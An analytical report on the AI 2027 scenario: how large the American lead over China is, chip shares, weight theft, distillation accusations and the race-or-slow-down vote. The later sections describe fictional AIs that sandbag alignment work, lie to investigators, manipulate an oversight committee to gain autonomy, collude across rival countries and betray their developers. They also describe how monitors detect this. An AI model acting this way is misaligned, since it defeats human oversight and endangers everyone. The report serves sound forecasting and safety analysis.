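# How AI 2027 depicts small leads between US and Chinese AI developers

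## The scenario and why its American lead is only a few months

AI 2027, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and about 2030. It was written by the organisation's Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material to make it more engaging. Much of the plot is a race between the leading American AI company and its Chinese rival. The Americans are ahead for nearly all of it, but only by months, and the American project's leaders have to decide whether they can risk giving up any of that lead to work on safety.

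AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess about the future, not a recommendation. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and on feedback from more than 100 people. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, knowing that vaguer claims are more likely to come true. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median dates were somewhat later. They are more confident in the story up to the end of 2026, because that part mostly extends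 existing trends. After that, they think it plausible that events run up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

### The two companies and the distance between them

The two main companies in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) are fictional, to avoid singling out real firms. OpenBrain is the American front-runner, and its successive models are named Agent-1 to Agent-5. DeepCent is the leading Chinese company and later the core of a national project. The companies compete over compute (the processing power of the chips that train and run AI) and algorithmic secrets (knowledge of training methods, which can leak by word of mouth). A finished model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

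AI 2027 uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI help as it would make in 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of all AI progress; the other half comes from adding compute. So when Agent-3 raises the multiplier to 4, the overall pace only about doubles. Because the multiplier is relative to the pace of research without AI, diminishing returns still arrive, but sooner. If human researchers would run into hard limits after five to ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

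A lead, in this report's sense, is the number of months since the front-runner had the capabilities its rival has now. The story gives it at several dates:

| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's position | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | Chinese companies are short of chips and only starting to pool them |
| August to October 2027 | Two months behind | China has stolen Agent-2's weights and learned the design of Agent-3 |
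| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | OpenBrain has kept using Agent-4 despite warning signs |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level | OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker model that it can monitor |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic work runs at 1.5 times the human pace in early 2026 and 25 times by August 2027, when DeepCent's runs at 10 times. At 25 times the human pace, OpenBrain does about four years of work in two months. The gap in capabilities between the two sides may well be growing even as the lead in months shrinks.

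Other American companies start out three to nine months behind OpenBrain, so in 2026 the Chinese company DeepCent ranks around the middle of them. In July 2027 those American companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so by late summer DeepCent is OpenBrain's closest rival.

*Why America Wins*, a follow-up post from AI Futures Project, puts China's lag at three to six months through 2028 and says China never fully closes the gap. This doesn't quite match the scenario, where the lag falls to two months before the October vote and disappears in one of the two endings. The dated figures in the table are a better guide to what the scenario depicts.

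### From five times the chips to a few months

Even a six-month lead looks small given how many chips the US has. The purpose of the follow-up post is largely to explain why the lead isn't bigger, although many of the readers it answers had instead complained that the scenario underrated China.

The best AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022 the American government has banned TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. Enforcement has been weak, and Chinese buyers have acquired a substantial number through loopholes and smuggling, but the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. For 2024 it puts the American share of advanced AI chips at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and everyone else's at 10%, and it expects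 little change through 2027. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the think tank RAND, gives similar estimates of 77% for the United States and 12% for China.

No single American company has close to 75%, however. The post estimates that Google, which probably has the most chips, has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, some of which it uses for work other than AI. OpenAI has 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, has barely 1%. A model's strength depends on how much compute a single project can use, so a country with fewer chips can partly catch up by concentrating them. In the scenario, the Chinese state does this by merging its companies' efforts from 2026, until one national project has 10% of the world's compute out of the country's 15%. The American companies stay separate, though the leader grows to between 15 and 20%. The leading American project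 therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, even though the US has five times as much as China overall.

AI 2027 argues that algorithms do little to widen the gap because the secrets leak. A rival can learn a lot by talking to a model, reading papers about it or hiring the people who built it, as well as through espionage. Both governments clamp down on leaks in the scenario. But many researchers would quit if they were confined to a military base without their phones, so AI 2027 predicts that some leaks will continue through 2027 and 2028.

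The post has no formula for turning shares of compute into months. A rough one follows from the scenario's supplement on chips. There, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. If compute is the only difference between two projects, the follower has today what the leader had some months ago, and the number of months is

12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(3.4).

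A ratio of 1.5 gives a lead of four months and a ratio of 2 gives just under seven, which is close to the three to six months in AI 2027. The ratio between the two countries is five, which would give about sixteen months. Most of the difference between a large American lead and a small one comes from assuming that China pools its chips and America does not.

Pooling cannot explain why the gap is already small in mid-2026, when the merger has only just begun and DeepCent is no more than six months behind. By the same arithmetic, if DeepCent's share of compute resembled DeepSeek's 1% against OpenAI's 5 to 10%, compute alone would put it 16 to 23 months behind. Leaked secrets must therefore be the main reason the early gap is so small, and AI 2027 does credit leaks for keeping all the big companies in both countries within about a year of each other. Someone who doubts that leaks help that much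 should expect a longer American lead in 2026, whatever China does with its chips afterwards.

AI 2027 regards its assumptions as generous to China: that American enforcement is weak throughout, that Chinese centralisation is almost complete in extent, and that it is nearly finished by 2027. Relaxing any of these assumptions widens the American lead.

### Whether more researchers would make up for fewer chips

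China has four times America's population and graduates twice as many doctoral students in science and engineering. Better algorithms can substitute for compute, so a large enough advantage in talent might make up for its shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project doubts that China has such an advantage, since American companies recruit worldwide. It argues that even an advantage of two to four times would hardly matter.

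The reason is that compute limits progress. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and adding people does not add chips. The authors had already modelled an extreme case of this for the stage when AI does the research itself. They increased the pool of talent a thousandfold, made every member as productive as the best human researchers, and held compute constant. Progress sped up only 25 times. They write that a factor of two to four "barely even registers" on that scale. They add that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which suggests that the company also considers compute more important.

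The inference from a thousandfold increase in researchers to a fourfold one is weaker than it looks. Suppose speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers. If a thousandfold increase makes progress 25 times as fast, the power is about 0.47, so doubling the researchers makes it 1.4 times as fast and quadrupling them makes it 1.9 times as fast. The real gain could be higher, because the first additional researchers should suffer less from the bottleneck than the last ones, or lower, because part of the 25 comes from the quality of the simulated researchers rather than their number. Either way, the bottleneck alone does not cancel a fourfold advantage. The authors' other points reduce it more. The gain would apply only to the algorithmic half of progress, and if secrets leak as freely as the authors believe, America would soon share in whatever Chinese researchers discovered.

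### Huawei's chips

The whole argument assumes that China cannot soon make enough good chips of its own. Huawei designs chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, but according to the post it has relied on TSMC for the wafers. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC is working on a domestic replacement, but its yields are lower and its performance is worse. It also lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The post predicts significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive years fell in the 2030s, when China's larger supply of electricity would also help. This is a sizeable concession, since its authors' own median dates were later than 2027.

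In a LessWrong discussion of a Huawei paper, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one reader complained that the forecast's section on compute production "basically completely ignores China". The paper describes CloudMatrix 384, which connects many Huawei chips at very high speed. A commenter there judged that it could in principle support training systems that rival Nvidia's within one to three years, leaving cost aside.

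The complaint is fair as a description of that section. Dean models the output of TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, which have about 90% and 60% of their respective markets, and expects the rest of the industry to follow similar trends. But Chinese chips appear in the next section, on who ends up with the compute, and in the story. In a footnote to the story, China adds 2 million Huawei 910C chips in the year to mid-2026. These chips equal 800,000 H100s in performance and make up more than half of the compute China gains that year.

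The reply in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* made the same point, that the forecast had counted domestic, smuggled and legally imported chips together. It added that CloudMatrix was still about half as cost-efficient as the hardware available to American companies, which were also investing four to five times as much. The cost-efficiency gap is based on an estimate in the follow-up post that Huawei's system needs around twice the wafer area and twice the memory area to match Nvidia's performance, even with Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory.

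Later evidence supports the reply. In a September 2026 report, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

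### China's share of compute, forecast and measured

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or some 3 million H100-equivalents (the processing power of that many H100 chips). That date has passed, and the figure can now be compared with real estimates.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) put the Chinese share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the top American cloud companies, and falling. At first sight, this makes AI 2027's estimate look far off. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, takes a figure of 11.5% from Epoch AI's ownership data, which makes the estimate look almost exactly right.

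Both numbers can be right because the 5% is a share of processing power, while the 11.5% is a share of the electricity the chips draw, and Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry lists a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide on more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each. China's overall share more than doubles when measured by electricity, but it does not triple because Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips. Dean's forecast is in H100-equivalents, so the 11.5% does not confirm it.

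The 5% figure is also an unfair test because it leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It also found that Google's roughly 5 million made up a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million at the time, close to Dean's forecast of 18 million. Adding the smuggled chips to the owned ones raises the Chinese share to about 9%, with a range of roughly 7 to 13%.

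Epoch AI's newest figure is calculated differently but is nearly the same. Its chip-imports explorer, launched on October 27, 2026, uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips have gone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI last updated the database on November 12.

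The main remaining unknown is how much compute Chinese developers rent abroad. Dean counted half of the compute owned outside the United States and China as Chinese use, because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, and arrived at 14% for late 2024. Epoch AI's ownership figures and the smuggling estimate in its *Chip smuggling* report both exclude such rentals. The 12% figure therefore looks a little high for chips located in China, but it may be about right for the compute that Chinese developers can use.

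The scenario probably overstates China's position, if anything, contrary to what its first critics feared. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander later put the American compute advantage at ten to one and growing, double the ratio in the follow-up post. Epoch AI's shares, 72% for the US and 10% for China, put it at about seven to one. The follow-up post gave China 15% of the world's compute and assumed it would pool two-thirds of that. If China instead has 10% and pools the same fraction, a leading American developer with 15 to 20% of the world's compute would be eight to eleven months ahead by the formula above, before counting any leaks or thefts.

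The pooling is the less certain part of that calculation. American compute does seem to be concentrating as AI 2027 predicted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In the scenario, a DeepCent-led collective uses almost half of China's AI compute by mid-2026, but in October 2026 Epoch AI was still describing six leading Chinese AI firms, each running its own business.

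## The theft of Agent-2 and how far it narrows the gap

Even with pooled chips, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and losing ground on algorithms, because its weaker models help less with research. Chinese spies already supply a steady flow of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, and China's leaders now want the weights as well.

The weights, a file of several terabytes on a well-defended server, are a much harder target. In AI 2027, China's cyber force thinks it can steal them with help from the spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its defences first. They wait, and get a stronger model by doing so. The latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, while Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027, triples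 it.

### The theft and the American response

OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. Only about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what the model can do. Several of them are spies for China, often people it can pressure through family there.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government in February 2027. The model is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once, so defence officials see it as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. These come too late to stop a state hacking operation, ordered by China's leaders, from stealing the model's weights with an insider's help. One of OpenBrain's own AI monitors flags an unusual transfer,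 and the company tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable. Russia also tries to steal the weights but fails because it started too late to infiltrate the right places.

The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to one site and cut that site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects later American attacks to be more effective. In the race ending, these attacks slow DeepCent's AI-assisted research by 10% in August and 40% in December, while Chinese attacks never slow OpenBrain by more than 5%.

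The government tightens its control over OpenBrain in steps. Military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team right after the theft. By May, everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathise with AI safety. It fears that the last group might become whistleblowers. Because of the theft, OpenBrain therefore loses some of the people most likely to argue for caution later in the year.

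By August the US government regards the arms race as real. American officials draw up plans to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres and, as a last resort, to attack Chinese ones. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

### How six months becomes two

With the stolen weights, DeepCent can run as many copies of Agent-2 as its chips allow and use them for AI research, without having spent the time or compute needed to train the model. Agent-2 also helps with a particularly Chinese problem, since DeepCent's chips are of several kinds and hard to link together. Within about a month of getting the model, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

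The theft gives China no extra chips, and OpenBrain still has twice as much compute. OpenBrain also updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy soon falls behind. In March, OpenBrain's own copies help make the discoveries that lead to Agent-3.

In Dean's forecast, the theft's benefit to DeepCent fades within months. In December 2026, OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 2 and DeepCent's is 1.5. The multipliers are 5 and 4 in April 2027, two months after the theft, and 25 and 10 by August. Kokotajlo and colleagues put DeepCent's pace in August at half of OpenBrain's, mainly because DeepCent is short of compute.

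It may seem odd that a company moving at half the pace is only two months behind. The reason is that OpenBrain is accelerating. Suppose that the theft makes the two companies level in February, that OpenBrain's multiplier then grows exponentially from 3 to 25 by August, and that DeepCent makes half as much progress over those six months. Half of OpenBrain's progress since February then falls in the last seven weeks, so DeepCent is only seven weeks behind. If both companies carried on like this, the gap would level off at

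ln(2) / 0.35 ≈ 2 months,

where 0.35 is the monthly growth rate of OpenBrain's multiplier. So the two-month lead fits the scenario's other numbers, but it represents as much progress as DeepCent has made since the theft.

The gap will grow beyond two months only if DeepCent's pace drops below half of OpenBrain's. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the gap is more likely to grow than shrink, because the United States has tightened its export controls again and DeepCent must now train its own successors to Agent-2.

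### The secrets that keep leaking

Besides the stolen weights, a spy helps China narrow the gap. The spy, who is not a Chinese national, gets through the security clearances and keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August, when the US government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the spy. By then China knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

The weights bring DeepCent level with OpenBrain in February, and the secrets help it follow what OpenBrain does next. AI 2027 never shows DeepCent getting only one of them, so it gives no way to tell how much of the four-month gain comes from each. Both seem necessary, though. DeepCent would start behind OpenBrain without the weights, and if it lacked the secrets, it would have to rediscover the methods behind Agent-3 on its own, which would make even half of OpenBrain's pace hard to sustain.

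Algorithmic secrets are also harder to protect than weights. In Dean's estimate, stealing the weights means moving about 2 terabytes a month, while a kilobyte of text can hold an important algorithmic insight. (Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but the ratio of these figures is two billion.) Around 1,000 employees at a leading company know such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

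Dean therefore rates weights and secrets separately, on a scale that RAND devised for the security of AI models. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the strongest attacker that a company can reliably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs with up to $1,000
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, with up to $10,000
- SL3: major criminal groups and disloyal insiders, with up to $1 million
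- SL4: routine operations by state intelligence agencies, with up to $10 million
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people

For weights, Dean takes "reliably" to mean a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal them within two months. The forecast for OpenBrain is as follows, where "compromised" employees are those leaking to China as spies or under coercion:

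| Date | Level for weights | Level for secrets | Employees with access to key secrets | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

In February 2027, OpenBrain can keep out criminals but not a foreign government that makes stealing Agent-2 a priority, so the theft doesn't require unusual luck. At a workshop on AI security in November 2024, 21 of the 27 experts the team polled agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. The last spy is closer to an even chance. In a second poll, of only ten people, the average estimate was a 51% chance that an American government project with 200 carefully chosen researchers would contain at least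 one spy or coerced person, and a 32% chance for a Chinese project.

### Whether China could steal Agent-3 and Agent-4 too

If China can steal Agent-2, it is unclear why it would stop there. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March and Agent-4 in September but does not reach SL5 until December. Another theft could cut OpenBrain's lead to a few weeks just before it has to decide whether to slow down.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes Agent-3 harder to steal by restricting how much data can leave its data centres. The active part of the Agent-2 theft lasted less than two hours, but once OpenBrain has closed many of its fast outside connections, copying Agent-3's roughly 10 terabytes would take more than three months. The restrictions slow OpenBrain's research only a little. They would not guarantee safety against China's best effort, but American intelligence agencies are confident that the agencies would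 at least detect such an operation in advance.

A theft could still be worthwhile despite the delay. If China began in May, it could have Agent-3 by the end of August, when Agent-3 is still OpenBrain's best model. Whether it would be worthwhile therefore depends on detection, about which AI 2027 is more optimistic than the experts were. The ten people in the second poll gave a 47% chance that the American government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. In the story, the White House learns of the first theft almost at once.

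Restricting outgoing data also works less well for smaller files. Dean expects frontier models to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December as algorithms become more efficient, which would halve the time a theft takes unless OpenBrain tightened the restrictions to match. A compressed copy that kept most of a model's abilities would be even smaller. A second theft before December is therefore quite plausible under the scenario's assumptions, and OpenBrain looks fairly lucky to have a two-month lead in October.

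### Security and copying in 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence about the security of real AI companies. Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at about SL2 for weights in December 2024 and Google possibly at SL3, and expected the leading American AI companies to stay at SL2 until 2026. This is an outsider's estimate and depends on an assumption about how many employees could work directly with the weights.

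No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of an American frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has occurred, since a victim might not notice or might keep quiet. American companies and agencies have instead alleged distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June the company accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had yet seen. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale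 Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of press coverage, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total for three companies.

Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made their own accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI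 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three named in February had responded by the time it published, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang's article in that newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. In September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

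The accusers are competitors of the accused or the government of a rival country, but the detail and number of their separate accusations make it very likely that some distillation took place. It is much less clear how much it helped, because the figures count exchanges and tokens, not the resulting improvement in the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

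A thief gets the whole model at once, even if its owner has never released it, whereas a company that distils a model must be able to query it and then train its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, points out that this still takes a minimum amount of compute. In the scenario, DeepCent could have distilled Agent-1, which OpenBrain released in early 2026, but not Agent-2, which OpenBrain kept to itself. Its next good opportunity would be Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that goes on sale in July 2027. Distillation therefore mainly narrows the gap between released models, but OpenBrain's most important lead is in unreleased ones.

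A developer can distil every new release, while China in AI 2027 expects only one chance at a theft. Repeated distillation would tend to keep a follower at a steady distance, whereas the theft of Agent-2 suddenly narrows the gap, which then widens again. Anthropic attributes the small real-world gap partly to distillation and partly to Chinese developers' access to smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and thinks that stopping both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but if it is even partly right, the length of the American lead depends on how well companies police their customers' accounts as well as how well they guard their model weights.

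## The October 2027 vote on racing or slowing down

In September 2027 OpenBrain, still two months ahead of DeepCent, finishes Agent-4, its first model that does AI research better than any human. With 300,000 copies running, the company's progress multiplier rises to about 50. OpenBrain also puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, because the model is superhuman at hacking and the company fears more Chinese infiltration.

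Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those OpenBrain meant to instil. AI 2027 says this happened because training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and OpenBrain could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. Its next job is to design Agent-5, which it intends to make loyal to itself rather than to OpenBrain.

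### The evidence against Agent-4

OpenBrain's researchers suspect this but cannot prove it. Agent-3, which helps monitor its successor, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks (work on giving AIs the intended goals). Noise ought to make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models suggest that if Agent-4 were scheming, OpenBrain's training would not correct the problem and its tests would not reliably detect it.

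There are innocent explanations for the evidence of scheming. The probes are prone to false alarms, models often respond oddly to small changes, and the experiments show only that scheming could go unnoticed, not that any is happening. AI 2027 adds that a real company might well find no such evidence, so OpenBrain is fairly lucky to have some before the vote.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they worry about handing the lead to China. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public backlash pushes the White House to tighten its control over OpenBrain. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4.

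### The two sides' arguments

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project now depends on a model that may be working against it. They see a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They think a slowdown would sacrifice the lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The CEO proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain adds some safety training and improves monitoring but continues research at almost full speed.

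The opponents don't list the government's August plan to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres among their alternatives. Nobody else in the story's account of the debate mentions it either, although officials made the plan in case the lead came under threat.

A simple way to set out the choice is that slowing down is better if

p × T > q × C,

where p is how much it reduces the chance of an AI takeover, q is how much it raises the chance that China wins, and T and C are how bad those two outcomes would be. A longer lead makes q smaller. It tells the committee nothing about whether Agent-4 is misaligned, which is most of what they disagree about. A member who thinks the warning signs are false alarms will want to continue even with a lead of a year, and one who is nearly sure of a takeover will want to stop even with a lead of a week.

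In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. Two members changing sides would reverse the result. DeepCent is two months behind in both endings. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment.

### How long two months would last

Opponents of a slowdown talk as if a two-month lead allowed at most two months of delay. OpenBrain might have somewhat longer, as the following illustration (not from the scenario) suggests.

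Suppose that OpenBrain's multiplier rises steadily from 10 in June to 25 in August. It averages 17.5, so those two months contain

2 × 17.5 = 35 months

of algorithmic progress at the ordinary human pace. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10. If it stayed there, DeepCent would need 3.5 months to cover the same ground. It would really need longer, because with half the compute it has a slower basic pace to multiply.

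DeepCent's multiplier would rise above 10. If it grew exactly as OpenBrain's had, and compute made no difference, DeepCent would catch up in two months. OpenBrain could therefore pause for at least about two months without losing its lead, and the real figure might be closer to four.

By October the same lead represents much more work. OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 25 to 50 to 70 in two months, and in that time the company has made about eight years of ordinary progress. But DeepCent is also faster by then. If its multiplier has reached 25, it would need just under four months to make the same progress, about as long as before.

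All this assumes that OpenBrain only stops development. If it also has to give up its best model, as the safety team wants, DeepCent has less catching up to do.

### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 becomes more careful and continues designing Agent-5, which OpenBrain starts using internally in November. Agent-5 is better at company politics than any human. It ensures that the committee sees reassuring evidence, and it asks for more autonomy. The committee is easy to persuade, partly because nothing bad has happened since the vote and partly because China is only a few months behind.

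By now DeepCent's lag has grown from two months to three. China's leader understands that the United States might soon be able to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

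The argument for continuing in October was that the US lead was too small to risk, and in November it is that the lead is too valuable to bargain away. Both can be true, since a small lead makes a unilateral pause riskier and a growing one makes a treaty less attractive to the side that is ahead. But together they give anyone who puts little weight on misalignment a reason to continue whatever the size of the lead, and nobody in the story names a lead at which the Americans would stop.

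The extra month does not help the Americans. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and in 2028 it reaches an agreement with Agent-5. The two later propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor serves the AIs' interests rather than either country's, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

### The slowdown ending

After a vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the shared memory through which its copies communicate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question isolated copies of the model about its earlier research. Since the copies can no longer agree on a story, they tell contradictory lies. The contradictions convince OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down and build Safer-1, a model that has to reason in readable English.

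Safer-1 is misaligned too, but the researchers can see what it is thinking. The price is speed:

| Date | OpenBrain's best model in use | Position relative to DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027, at the vote | Agent-4, which reaches a multiplier of 70 | Two months ahead |
| November 2027 | Safer-1, with a multiplier of 20 | Lead shrinking |
| December 2027 | Safer-1, still improving | Level |
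| January 2028 | Safer-2, about as capable as Agent-4 was in October | Not stated |
| February 2028 | Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200 | Slightly ahead of DeepCent-1, which has 150 |

OpenBrain therefore takes about three months to get back to where it was, but its lead was only two months. If DeepCent had kept to its schedule, it would have reached OpenBrain's October level in December, a month before OpenBrain returned to it. The two companies are level in December, so DeepCent must have slowed down as well. It has less compute than OpenBrain, and by December American cyberattacks and the precautions DeepCent has to take against them are slowing it by about 25%.

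OpenBrain gets the rest of what it needs from other American companies. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five next-largest developers and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's 10%. By the rough formula given earlier, its compute advantage is now worth about sixteen months, up from just under seven. Compute also matters more now, because AIs do all the research on both sides and a brilliant human idea can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. In February the cyberattacks are slowing China by 40%.

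These reserves make most of the slowdown possible. The lead allows for roughly the first two months, and without the merger and the sabotage OpenBrain would probably have ended up behind. The merger also depends on the rival CEOs, who accept it in exchange for a place in the new project. AI 2027 expects that it would have been a huge political and legal nightmare if they had resisted. The merger can happen only once, so if Safer-3 turned out to be misaligned, OpenBrain would have no comparable pool of American compute left to absorb.

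OpenBrain's regained lead is tiny when measured in months. If its multiplier grows from about 70 in January to 200 in February, it passes 150 only about a week before it reaches 200. On that rough estimate, DeepCent is about a week behind. In April, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain relies on Safer-4, its first superintelligence, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is too close. This time the model is aligned, though the researchers have no way to be sure.

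DeepCent has no such reserves. It suspects its own model has the same problem as Agent-4, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government orders it to find an alignment method that barely reduces performance, and the one DeepCent chooses fails. In July 2028, its next model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in a deal with Safer-4. The previous December, China had again wanted a mutual slowdown because the merger made it fear that America would build an insurmountable lead, but the talks failed, as they did in the race ending.

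### How plausible the slowdown is

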